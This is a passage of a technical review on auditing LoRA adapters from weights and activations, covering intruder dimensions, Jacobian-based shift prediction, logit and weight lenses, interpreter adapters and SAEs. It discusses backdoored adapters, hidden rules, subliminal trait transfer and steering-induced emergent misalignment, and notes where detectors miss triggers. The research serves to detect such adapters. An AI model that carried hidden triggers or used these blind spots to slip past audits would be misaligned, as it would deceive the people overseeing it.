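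The thresholds also predicted behaviour. Xie and Alanwar increased the strength of each of 16 adapters until the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, exceeded 1.5 times the base model's. The strength at which this happened had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median measured threshold. An auditor can measure these thresholds from the adapter and base weights without running the model on any text.

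Size alone doesn't account for the damage. Xie and Alanwar strengthened either the layers above their predicted thresholds or the layers below them, adding the same total norm in both cases. In Mistral-7B, at twice the normal strength, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the layers above and to 39 when they strengthened the layers below. In Qwen2.5-7B, the increases were only 4.2 and 2.7, even at four times the normal strength. The two sets contain different layers, and the model may also be more sensitive to some layers than to others.

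In practice, controlling an adapter's overall size was nearly enough to limit the damage. In Mistral-7B, a rank-256 adapter raised perplexity by 4.71. Capping each layer's strength according to its threshold reduced the increase to 1.77, but a uniform cap with the same average strength worked about as well. Retraining at half the learning rate reduced the increase to 1.12. On Qwen, where intruder dimensions were much rarer, the cap made almost no difference.

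Other studies show that the number of intruder dimensions depends on more than the use of LoRA. *VeFA* (2025) also found them in RoBERTa, but a moderate number could carry a large part of a layer's update, and a large number could carry only a small part. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) describes LoRA updates to BERT and RoBERTa that stay partly aligned with the original directions and have largest singular values far below those of the original weights. Such updates should produce few intruder dimensions. Different training settings could explain the disagreement, since Shuttleworth and colleagues got more intruder dimensions with higher learning rates. The base model also matters, since Xie and Alanwar used the same recipe on two models and found intruder dimensions in 91% of the layers of the rank-256 Mistral adapter but in none of its OLMo-2 counterpart's.

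### Comparisons across training methods

Intruder dimensions do not reliably predict forgetting when full fine-tuning is compared with LoRA. Full fine-tuning produces almost no intruder dimensions because it spreads the update over many directions. Xie and Alanwar measured about 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest singular value was typically less than 1% of the critical strength. Yet Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on a single task generally caused more forgetting than LoRA, even when both reached the same accuracy. Ranking those models by intruder dimensions would therefore usually have given the wrong order. When the same team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, however, LoRA forgot more.

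Shuttleworth and colleagues report that effective rank could not explain the differences in behaviour between LoRA and full fine-tuning either. It also depends on LoRA's scaling constant, α. At high ranks, fixing α at 8 gave a much lower effective rank than setting it to twice the rank, although task accuracy was similar.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) computes five spectral statistics for each of the query, key, value and output updates, and reports that backdoored adapters have more concentrated singular values than benign ones. But a detector that looks for a concentrated spectrum, using a cut-off learned from one collection of adapters, could flag a harmless high-rank adapter just because its developer kept α at 8.

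In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared predictors of forgetting across supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a small network to recognise digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Several measures of the size of the weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The measure that weighted each change by the weight's importance for the old task explained no more than the largest singular value did. The size of the activation shift explained 52% to 55%.

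The best predictor was how much fine-tuning changed the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models. It explained 96% of the variation in the small network and 71% in experiments with language models. However, in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. So this measure can fail too, and computing it requires running both models.

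The evidence therefore supports using size to predict severity among adapters made with one recipe, and using intruder dimensions to predict forgetting among LoRA adapters trained in similar ways. No study here shows that either predicts behaviour across training methods.

### Separating the method from the objective

Shenfeld and colleagues used a design that would suit the study of adapters. They wanted to know why models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers and also from wrong ones, so they compared four training methods that covered every combination of these two properties. The two methods that used the model's own answers behaved alike, whether or not they used wrong ones, so the source of the answers was the important difference.

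The same approach could supply the combinations missing from Paul's design, and HH-RLHF has the necessary data. SFT on the rejected replies to the harmlessness questions would produce harmful adapters, and DPO on the original preferences would produce harmless ones. Each combination would need several random seeds, separate samples of the data, and a range of ranks, learning rates and training lengths. Adapters from the same training run should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, and every adapter should be tested for both harmful compliance and helpfulness.

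Researchers could then train a detector on Paul's two original groups and apply it to the two new ones. If it flagged the harmless DPO adapters and passed the harmful SFT adapters, it would be detecting the training method. If it flagged only the harmful SFT adapters, it would be detecting the harmful objective, and it would be worth testing whether its scores also rank adapters by how often they comply with harmful requests.

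## Disputed point: can the passage through later layers be predicted?

An adapter's output passes through many frozen layers before it affects the text. If a few measurements of the base model were enough to predict how those layers change the adapter's output, an auditor could take the measurements once and reuse them for every adapter trained on that model. But if the change depends heavily on the prompt and on the size of the adapter's output, the auditor has to run each adapter.

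### From the point of entry to the output

Suppose a vector δ enters the residual stream after some layer, either from an adapter or from a researcher who adds it. The stream is a sum, so δ itself reaches the final layer unchanged, along a path known as the skip connection. Later blocks also read the altered stream and write something different as a result. To first order, a block's response is J_Fδ, where J_F is the block's Jacobian, so the shift after the block is δ + J_Fδ. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which studies how disturbances spread in reasoning models, writes its squared length as

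‖δ‖² + ‖J_Fδ‖² + 2δ·J_Fδ.

If δ has length 5 and the response has length 3, their sum has length 8 when they point the same way, about 5.8 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The last case resembles self-repair, which interpretability researchers described in 2023 and 2024. After they deleted one component's output, later components often compensated for part of the missing output. Attention heads also copy part of δ to later tokens, so a vector that enters at one position can affect many others.

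Normalisation limits these responses. To first order, a block does not respond to the part of δ that lies along the stream. Its response to the rest of δ is proportional to the size of that part relative to the stream, whose length generally grows with depth as the layers add their outputs.

For example, let the stream be (10, 0) at an early layer and (100, 0) near the top, and let δ be (0, 5). Adding δ turns the stream by 27° at the early layer but only 3° near the top. Now suppose a block in between rescales the stream to length one and adds 20 times the rescaled stream's second coordinate to the shift. If δ was added early, that coordinate is 0.447, so the block adds 8.9 and the shift grows from 5 to 13.9, which turns the stream by 8° near the top. If the block instead subtracts 10 times the coordinate, the shift shrinks to 0.5 and the turn is 0.3°. Adding δ near the top turns the stream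 by 3° in both cases because δ never passes through this block.

Normalisation also makes the response depend on strength: doubling the early vector raises the final shift only from 13.9 to 24.1.

### Amplified and damped directions

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They subtracted the identity matrix from each Jacobian to separate the blocks' responses from the skip connection. In Llama, the remainder's Frobenius norm was 0.96 times that of the whole Jacobian early in the network and 0.52 times late in the network. Early layers therefore transform a vector heavily, while late layers pass on more of it unchanged.

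Two vectors of equal length that enter at the same layer can have very different effects, because the gain depends on direction as well as layer. In Llama's first five layers, the largest gain was about a million times the smallest. The ratio fell to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers and rose to between 100,000 and a million in the late ones.

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to describe the whole passage. The Jacobian of Llama's last layer had an effective rank of 436 (here computed from the squared singular values). The product for all 32 layers had an effective rank of 6.7, in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The product's effective rank was 5.9 for Gemma and about 42 for OLMo. It was about 326 for OLMo with random weights, so training produced most of the narrowing. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B, where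 a small number of directions at layer 12 carry most of the gain.

A direction with a gain of 1 keeps its full length, but it adds very little to the effective rank when another direction has a gain of 1,000. Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven of Llama's input directions survive to the end is therefore too strong.

The narrowing should still make prediction easier, because a vector's effect would depend mainly on its components along a few directions. Trained adapters probably write along these directions more than random adapters would, since backpropagation multiplies the output error by the transposed Jacobian, which makes the gradient larger along high-gain directions. The narrowing might also explain how adapters with different write directions can cause similar shifts in later layers, as Nadaf's misaligned adapters may have done. But these figures don't show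 whether the high-gain directions are the same for every text.

### Very strong vectors

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved what happens when a steering vector v becomes extremely strong. If a researcher adds αv at every token position and α grows without limit, the scores for the next token approach

W · norm(v),

where norm is the final normalisation and W is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. Every block reads a normalised stream, so its response stays bounded however large α becomes, while the skip connection carries the whole of αv to the end. The vector eventually swamps both the blocks' responses and the prompt.

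To predict the passage, the auditor therefore needs only the Jacobian for a very weak vector, and only the final normalisation and W for a very strong one. Useful steering vectors and trained adapters lie somewhere between these extremes.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed moderate steering strengths in a simplified model that has no layers between the steered vector and the token scores. As strength increases, the probability of most tokens related to the target concept rises and then falls, as a few tokens come to dominate. The peak comes at a different strength for each context. The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. The model's average prediction loss rises with the square of the strength near zero, because changing a perfectly trained model cannot lower its loss.

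Experiments with 11 language models and 12 concepts mostly agreed with the theory. The loss had the predicted U shape near zero and levelled off at high strength. The S-shaped curve had exceptions, partly because punctuation sometimes became the most likely output. When the vectors were added at middle or late layers, the tokens that dominated at high strength were more closely related to the concept. For joy, they included "happiness" and "ecstatic". These results support the general shapes of the curves the theory predicts, but an auditor also needs to know at what strength a particular adapter's effect peaks.

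### Misalignment at different strengths and layers

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison with adapters in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a LoRA adapter on insecure code, measured its average activation shift on the training prompts, and added multiples of that shift to the unadapted model. A strength of 1 adds the shift at its measured size. They counted a reply as misaligned if it was coherent and complied with a harmful request.

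In Qwen3.5-27B, they added the shifts at each of the first 16 of 64 layers and tested 313 harmful requests. At strength 1, one reply was misaligned (0.3%). The share of misaligned replies rose to 8.6% at strength 2 and 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. By then the model was losing coherence, not returning to safe behaviour. Only 20% of the replies were coherent at strength 3, and only four of the 313 were at strength 5, where much of the output was stray formatting markers.

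On the same benchmark, the adapter itself produced 19.8% misaligned replies, while its average shifts, applied at their natural size, produced 0.3%. If anything, those shifts should have been too strong in the early layers, because each layer's shift already includes what earlier layers passed on. The shifts left out the adapter's effects above layer 15 and the variation in its effect between inputs, and either omission could explain the difference.

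Cao and colleagues also compared four groups of layers at strength 3.

| Layers with added vectors | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| 19–23 | 10.2% |
| 21–24 | 14.4% |
| 22–25 | 33.6% |
| 24–25 | 0.3% |

They conclude from the last row that adding vectors at higher layers would not cause misalignment. However, layers 24 and 25 are only about 40% of the way through the model, and both belong to the most effective group. The result could be near zero because vectors at two layers were too weak, since the other groups had four or five. None of the groups includes late layers. The main experiment also gave 23.3% for layers 22–25 with apparently the same settings, so the figures are noisy or depend on details of the set-up.

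An adapter's average shift can be a poor guide to its behaviour, because the shift can produce more or less misalignment than the adapter itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, the insecure-code adapter produced 0.6% misaligned replies, but three times its average shift produced 20.5%. In Qwen3.5-27B, an adapter trained on secure code produced 9.9% misaligned replies, but three times its average shift produced none, and every reply was coherent. So even predicting the average shift perfectly might not be enough to predict behaviour.

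### The averaged Jacobian and its critics

The case for prediction relies on the averaged Jacobian, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used to interpret Claude models. They differentiated the final-layer vectors at a position and all later positions with respect to the stream at that position in an earlier layer. Summing these derivatives, then averaging over positions and texts, gives one matrix J̄ for each starting layer. The same procedure could end at any intermediate layer. For an adapted matrix with weight change ΔW and mean input μ, J̄ predicts an average shift of J̄ΔWμ. An auditor could compute J̄ and μ once from the base model and then evaluate new adapters by matrix multiplication alone.

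The product J̄ΔWμ isn't exactly the average of the first-order shifts, because J varies between inputs. The difference is the average of (J − J̄)ΔW(z − μ), which is large if the inputs that activate the adapter most strongly are also those whose shifts the later layers transform unusually.

Critics can therefore make three objections: the predicted average may be wrong because of this difference, individual shifts may differ greatly from even a correct average, and trained adapters may be too strong for any first-order formula. The first two are most serious for query and key updates, whose effects depend on the prompt's content. A rare backdoor trigger would hardly affect μ or J̄. The results on steering strength support the third objection, though mostly for vectors stronger than a trained adapter's average shift.

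### How well linear predictions have done

The best result comes from steering vectors. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed J̄ from a few hundred short Wikipedia passages for each model. For each word, they multiplied the transpose of J̄ by the vector the model uses to score that word at the output. This gives the direction that raises the word's score most, on average and to first order. Halfway through the network, they added a vector in this direction with the length of a typical residual-stream vector at that layer. In 18 of 19 language models, this made the chosen word the most likely one for 92–100% of the 300 words tested. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 52% when they added the vector halfway through the network and 98.7% when they added it about three-quarters of the way through.

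J̄ also predicted the side effects on other words. The predicted and measured changes in log-probability had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01–0.04 when Murphy and Brostow shuffled the words. This is a strong result because the vectors were as large as the stream itself, and a first-order formula is only guaranteed to hold for small vectors.

This is still an easier test than an adapter would pose. The researchers used J̄ to choose the vectors, so they lie in directions where J̄ predicts a large effect. The researchers also subtracted the average change for each vector and each word before comparing, and a rank correlation ignores errors in size. An adapter's shift might lie in directions where the gain is small on average but varies greatly between texts. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that even the Jacobian for one phrase can be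 reused. The Jacobian computed on "The Golden Gate" steered a sentence about a painting towards the bridge, though this example doesn't show how often such reuse works.

For trained adapters, Kunda and colleagues provide the closest evidence. Their steering vectors average JΔWz itself, which avoids the error in J̄ΔWμ. They also tested vectors at every layer, which removes one disadvantage of their main experiment. The table shows how often the models wrote in the desired styles.

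| Model | Vectors at one layer | Vectors at all layers | Adapters' weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.4% | 76.4% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 32.6% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.8% | 33.7% | 68.5% |

Steering at all layers closed most of the gap on Qwen but not on the other two models, where the failures depended on the style. On Mistral, the all-layer vectors produced bullet points 64% of the time, compared with 91% for the weights, but elaborate analogies only 0.3% of the time, compared with 78%. Gemma showed the same pattern. On Qwen, the vectors produced analogies 70% of the time, so a fixed vector can produce them even though an analogy has to fit the question.

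These scores can't show whether higher-order effects or variation between prompts caused the failures, because Kunda and colleagues measured only the style of the text. No published study appears to have compared linear predictions with the measured activation shifts that trained adapters cause.

### A test on trained adapters

Such a comparison would need adapters from several training methods, including some that change only output and down matrices and some that change only queries and keys. Researchers would estimate μ and J̄ by running the base model on one collection of text, then predict each adapter's shift at every layer. They should average the Jacobian of the whole passage between two layers rather than multiply the averages for single layers. If two layers both double a vector on the same half of the texts and reduce it to zero on the rest, the average gain of the passage is 2,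 but the product of the two average gains is 1.

They would then run the base and adapted models on the same new texts, so that differences in generated text can't affect the measured shifts. Comparing four predictions would show where any error comes from.

| Prediction | What it omits |
|---|---|
| ΔWμ, carried forward by the skip connection alone | all responses of later layers |
| J̄ΔWμ | variation between inputs; higher-order effects |
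| JΔWz, computed separately for each input | higher-order effects |
| Average shift measured on other texts | variation between inputs |

The first row applies only to output and down matrices. The third row requires a calculation for every adapter and input, but not the full Jacobian. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses automatic differentiation to compute the product of a Jacobian and a vector directly. For later positions, it fixes the tokens to a recorded continuation, which would also suit this test.

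The researchers should report both the cosine and the error in each shift relative to the shift's length, since a prediction can have the right direction but the wrong size. Gröger and colleagues' trained vectors kept 90% of their gain when rotated by up to 34° towards a random direction, so a cosine of about 0.83 might be enough for some behaviours. Repeating the test with each adapter at a quarter, half and twice its normal strength would show where the first-order formula stops working.

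Behaviour needs a separate comparison because of results like those for the secure-code adapter. Researchers could add the predicted shifts to the base model's activations and compare its replies with the adapted model's. As a control, they could do the same with the measured average shifts. If those also failed to reproduce the adapted model's replies, a better prediction of the average would not help, and the auditor would need the shifts for individual inputs.

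If J̄ΔWμ came close to the measured average shift on new texts and reproduced the behaviour, an auditor could screen adapters without running them. If only JΔWz worked, the objection about variation between inputs would be right, and the auditor would have to choose prompts carefully. If JΔWz worked at quarter strength but failed at full strength, the adapters would be too strong for linear prediction, and only running them would reliably show what they do.

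## Methods that translate between weight structure and activation structure

An auditor may be able to find out roughly what an adapter learned even if nobody can calculate its exact activation shift. The methods differ mainly in what they need besides the adapter file and the base model's weights. Some need almost nothing else, some need labelled adapters or sample text, and some need activations from both the base model and the adapted model. All of them can produce a plausible answer that has little to do with the adapter, so each needs a check.

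### Reading write directions as words

The unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the model's normalised final vector into token scores, can also turn a write direction into a list of words. The auditor takes the SVD of an update to an output or down matrix, picks a write direction u, and computes

token scores = W_U(γ ⊙ u),

where γ contains the fixed scales that the final normalisation applies to each coordinate. If later blocks don't respond to u, the skip connection carries it to the end, and the highest-scoring tokens are those that writing along u makes more likely. Researchers call this way of reading a vector the logit lens. The SVD leaves the sign of u arbitrary, so the lowest-scoring tokens matter as much as the highest.

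A value update needs an extra step because its write directions lie in a head's value space. The auditor first multiplies the write direction b by the head's output matrix W_O:

token scores = W_U(γ ⊙ W_O b).

For example, suppose the value space has two dimensions, the stream has three, and W_O has the rows (0, 1), (0, 0) and (2, 0). W_O maps the value direction b = (1, 0) to (0, 0, 2), so the update writes along the third coordinate of the stream. Code that skipped W_O and padded b with a zero would read the words for the first coordinate instead. When several heads share one stored value matrix, the auditor has to multiply each head's part of b by that head's part of W_O, and gets a separate list of words for each head.

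Query and key updates can't be read this way, because the direction in which they move the head's output depends on the prompt. For a query update, the auditor can still compute W_Kᵀb, where W_K is the key matrix. If we ignore position encodings, the update makes the head attend more to tokens that point along this residual stream direction (or less, if the read direction's dot product with the current token is negative). This indicates which tokens the head will copy from, but not what the model will write.

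*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) tested the projection on adapters for Qwen3-8B that encode "skills", which are documents of instructions for tasks such as reviewing code. A separate network generated each adapter from its document. The weights of adapters for different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, so the researchers subtracted the average update before reading the write directions. Of an adapter's top 40 words, 73% then appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in other documents. Without the subtraction, the figures were 40% and 8%. The method recovers much of a skill's vocabulary, but a list of words doesn't show whether an instruction is to do something or never to do it.

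The projection failed to reveal hidden rules. Swadha and colleagues trained an adapter to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and to enter the command "inventory" just before the winning action. "Inventory" ranked first in the projection, but it also ranked first for an adapter trained without the rule, as did most other commands. An auditor who had looked only at the adapter trained with the rule would have thought the projection had revealed it.

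### Word directions from inside the base model

The unembedding matrix can also misread vectors in early layers, because later blocks may transform them before they reach the output. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested whether image patches showing a dog could be read as "dog" and not "cat". The logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, while a lens based on the later layers' Jacobian worked from the first layer. In the late layers of three Qwen models from the same study, however, the logit lens worked better.

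Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026) avoided the problem by measuring a direction for each word inside the base model. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. For example, they gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B a system prompt about loving cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then trained a rank-8 adapter for the same base model on 100,000 of these replies. When asked what animal it loved, the adapted model (the student) named a cat in 42% of its answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

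To find a word's direction, the researchers averaged the base model's activations at the end of four phrases such as "This is a cat", subtracted the mean for the other candidate words, and scaled the result to length one. Their "weight lens" gives each word w the score

s(w) = sum over m of ‖τᵀΔWₘ‖²,

where m runs over the output and down matrices and τ is the word's direction at the layer to which matrix m writes. A high score means that the update can write strongly along the word's direction. Computing it doesn't require running the student.

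Amjith and colleagues tested the lens on 30 students with six traits (three animals and three colours). They compared it with two other methods. One ranks possible answers by how much the student's probability for each has risen. The other compares the word directions with the student's average activation shift on text.

| Method | Trait first among 30 options | Trait in top ten of 12,688 words |
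|---|---|---|
| Weight lens | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Average activation shift | 23 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Average activation shift, relative to other students | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Answer probabilities, relative to the base model | 5 of 30 | not tested |
| Answer probabilities, relative to other students | 17 of 30 | not tested |

Among the 12,688 words, the lens ranked the exact trait first for 24 students. For the other six, it ranked a closely related word first: "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. Without other students for comparison, generic words such as "awesome" dominated the activation shift. Here the weights alone identified the trait more clearly than the average activation shift alone, so running the model is not always more informative than reading the weights.

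The lens ranks some word first even for a student with no trait, so to detect whether there is a trait, Amjith and colleagues compared each score with those of ten neutral students. Over the English words, this perfectly separated 54 students with traits from the neutral ones. But the comparison requires neutral adapters made in the same way, which someone auditing a stranger's adapter may not have. The traits were also simple enough to name in one word or short phrase, and most of the experiments used one base model.

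### Learned maps from weights to text

Researchers can train a network to extract information from an adapter's weights instead of choosing a projection by hand. Han and colleagues feed the singular components of an adapter's update to a small transformer, which predicts the adapter's attributes and performance. Swadha and colleagues tried to recover the whole skill document. They trained an encoder to turn an adapter's weights into a soft prompt (a short series of learned vectors used in place of words), and a language model to write the document from the soft prompt and a list of related words and instructions.

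The documents looked reasonable and covered 22.7% of the original's key instructions, but the same writer covered 22.5% when the encoder received the weights of a different skill's adapter. The correct weights improved the prediction of the document by only 0.001 nats per token, or about one bit over 1,000 tokens, whereas identifying one of the 11,000 training documents would take about 13.4 bits.

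Another encoder, trained to match adapters with documents, picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills, so the weights did contain the information. The learned map failed to turn it into text. Any method that writes fluent descriptions therefore needs its output compared with what a wrong adapter produces.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, let the base model do the reading. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has three steps:

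1. Train thousands of adapters whose effects are known.
2. Attach each of them to the base model together with one further adapter, the interpreter. Ask a fixed question, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and train only the interpreter so that the model gives the right answer.
3. Attach the finished interpreter to an unfamiliar fine-tuned model and ask the same question.

In the first test, each rank-1 adapter made the model refer to a hidden topic, but only if the prompt began with a secret three-digit code in a set phrase. The researchers trained a rank-16 interpreter on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on 100 others. In the second test, they trained rank-8 adapters on 100 invented news stories each, and the interpreter had to supply the headline the stories shared. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

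| Method | Topics, Qwen3-4B | Topics, Gemma3-4B | Headlines, Qwen3-4B | Headlines, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter trained for this test | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Interpreter trained for the other test | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Same question without an interpreter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guess based on 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |

The interpreter identified topics that ordinary questions almost never revealed. It scored 4.66 on Qwen even when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data. It also worked on adapters of rank 2 to 64. On fully fine-tuned models, it scored 4.58 for Gemma but only 2.75 for Qwen.

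The main weakness, shown in the second row of the table, is that an interpreter trained on one kind of adapter was useless on the other, even though both kinds shared a base model and the researchers reformatted the interpreter's answers to suit the task. Goel and colleagues hope that larger and more varied training sets will help. Training more adapters is cheap, since a rank-1 topic adapter for Qwen3-4B cost under two cents of computing time, but an auditor would have to anticipate the kinds of change that real adapters contain.

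The method also failed to recover the triggers. Interpreters trained to report the secret code got it right for none of the 100 test adapters on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers are harder to name than hidden behaviours because the interpreter has to work backwards from whatever detects the trigger, rather than just set off some version of the behaviour. They leave open whether the interpreter responds to the weights or to the activations that the weights produce. Either way, the auditor has to run the fine-tuned model but needs no text beyond one question.

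Swadha and colleagues obtained similar results with whole documents. Their interpreters recovered 39–44% of the key instructions in unseen skills, compared with 1.3–1.5% with the wrong adapter attached. They recovered 90–93% of the prose from rank-64 adapters trained to recite a document, but 1–2% from adapters trained only on answers that a document had influenced. Those adapters still gave about half of the document's benefit on test tasks, so the interpreters could extract stored text but could not infer instructions from behaviour.

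### Adding sample inputs

To calculate what an adapter writes on average, an auditor can run the base model on some text, average the input to each adapted output or down matrix to get μ, and compute ΔWμ. The logit lens or a set of word directions can then turn each resulting vector into words. This method makes most sense when the adapter's outputs lie along nearly one line, as Wang and colleagues found for single-layer adapters.

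Multiplying by μ determines the sign that the SVD leaves arbitrary, and it can also change which direction looks most important. For example, the update from the start of the report has rows (0, 4, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its largest singular value, 4, corresponds to the first output coordinate. But if μ is (5, 0.5, 1), then ΔWμ is (2, 15, 0), so on average the adapter writes mostly along the second coordinate.

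The vector depends on the text and token positions used to estimate μ, so an auditor should compute it from at least two different collections of text. The auditor should also compare it with ΔWz for individual inputs, because large outputs of opposite sign can cancel and leave a small average.

Sample text also helps to interpret read directions. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) lists the text on which each component of a rank-1 reasoning adapter responds most strongly. One component responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics, and another to position numbers in molecule names. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how many components are interpretable.

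### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for recurring directions in a large collection of activations. It represents each vector h as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, plus a constant:

f = ReLU(Eh′ + e), with h′ = h − c,

reconstruction = Df + c.

The columns of D are the directions, usually called features. The vector f contains the amount of each feature, and ReLU replaces negative amounts with zero. Training adjusts E, D, c and e by rewarding accurate reconstructions and penalising the use of many features at once. Researchers then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it most.

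Prasanth K trained SAEs on the activation shifts of four Gemma-2-9B adapters with ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, at six layers each, and compared the SAEs' features with those of published SAEs for the base model. The closest matches between the two sets of features were hardly better than chance. Prasanth K also measured the angles between the sets' 256-dimensional main subspaces. The last column of the table gives approximate values for random subspaces in the model's 3,584 dimensions.

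| Measure | Reported | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean angle between subspaces | 73.7° | 77° |
| Angles above 70° | 66% | 75% |
| Angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

The angles are large, though slightly smaller than those between two random subspaces. Prasanth K takes them as rigorous evidence that adapters use directions largely separate from the base model's. One would expect such angles if the two lists of features were almost unrelated, but that could also happen because SAEs trained on different data find different features. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks the obvious control, a comparison of two SAEs trained separately on the base model.

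The new SAEs reconstructed shifts on unseen text with errors of 34% to 65% of the shift's length. The base-model SAEs had errors of 113% to 246%, worse than the 100% error from outputting zero. This comparison is probably unfair to the base-model SAEs, because each adds its constant c to every reconstruction, whereas subtracting one activation from another removes any constant they share. The problem should be worst where shifts are short, and the errors were largest at layer 5, where the shifts were shortest. A better test would pass the base and adapted activations through the SAE separately and then subtract the reconstructions.

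The new SAEs also learned from the whole accumulated shift after each layer, not from the BAx of any single matrix. Isolating one matrix's contribution would require recording BAz at that matrix, with z taken from the adapted model. The adapted models gave the same answers as the base model on the test prompts, so Prasanth K could not test whether any feature affects behaviour.

### Comparing the activations of both models

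Someone who can run both the base and finetuned models can measure activation shifts directly, without analyzing the weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues measured the average shifts at the middle layer on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. They used these averages for steering and interpreted them with the logit lens and Patchscope.

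Patchscope replaces the activation for the last token of a prompt with the vector. The prompt sets up a pattern in which each word repeats, so the model's next token tends to be a word for whatever the vector represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Across groups of models, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

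An AI agent then used these results to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the broad aim for 91% of them when it could ask the models five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. An agent with 50 questions but no activation results managed 39%. The method also worked when the researchers used the original pretrained model for the comparison instead of the chat model that was fine-tuned, so it doesn't need exactly the right base model.

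However, the models had unusually narrow training data. If every example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by always representing baking, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average shift with the base model's. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

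Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, agents on average could no longer identify even the broad subject. General chat training left few traces or none. The high success rate is therefore evidence only about narrow fine-tuning, and an auditor who finds no trace can't conclude that nothing changed.

*Weight Oracles* (2026) repeats the common objection that activation methods miss hidden behaviours unless researchers know which inputs to try. Minder and colleagues' results show that unrelated text can reveal a behaviour when the adapter shifts activations by the same amount on every input, though it probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

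In ALFWorld, activation shifts on suitable inputs distinguished an adapter with a hidden rule from two others, which projecting the weights had not done at all. Swadha and colleagues recorded the shifts at 200 points in the game, subtracted the average over the three ALFWorld adapters, and applied the logit lens. At layer 26, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with the hidden rule, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. They picked the layer after seeing the results, which makes the finding less secure.

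They also gave an AI agent access to both models and had it write instructions based on how the models' actions differed. These instructions raised the base model's success rate in the ordinary ALFWorld game from 25% to 58%. When the agent studied an adapter for a different task, the rate still reached 52%, so most of the improvement came from what the agent could work out for itself. Useful instructions are evidence about the adapter only if the agent could not have guessed them, as in a file-conversion task with arbitrary conventions. There, instructions based on the right adapter gave 21% exact matches, and those based on the wrong adapter gave none.

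### Turning an activation vector into a weight update

A researcher may also want to go in the opposite direction and store a steering vector b in an adapter. The usual LoRA file has no place for a new bias, but a rank-1 update can imitate one. If μ is the mean input to an output or down matrix, the update

ΔW = bμᵀ/‖μ‖²

turns an input z into b multiplied by (μ·z)/‖μ‖². It therefore adds exactly b to the mean input, but other inputs receive different amounts. With μ = (3, 4), the squared length is 25, and the results are as follows.

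| Input z | μ·z | Added by the update | Added by a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | b | b |
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96b | b |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | nothing | b |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −b | b |

The update adds exactly b on average over the inputs that define μ. Checking only the average shift would therefore suggest a perfect conversion, even if the individual shifts varied widely. The update resembles a bias if the inputs vary little along μ compared with μ's length, as they may in models with a large mean input.

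Another read direction can sometimes bring the update closer to adding b to every input. Suppose the second input coordinate is always 4 and the first varies around 3 with a standard deviation of 3. The update above then adds b with a strength that varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.36. With the read direction (0, ¼), it adds exactly b to every input. The read direction a that minimizes the mean squared difference between a·z and 1 solves Σa = μ, where Σ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs.

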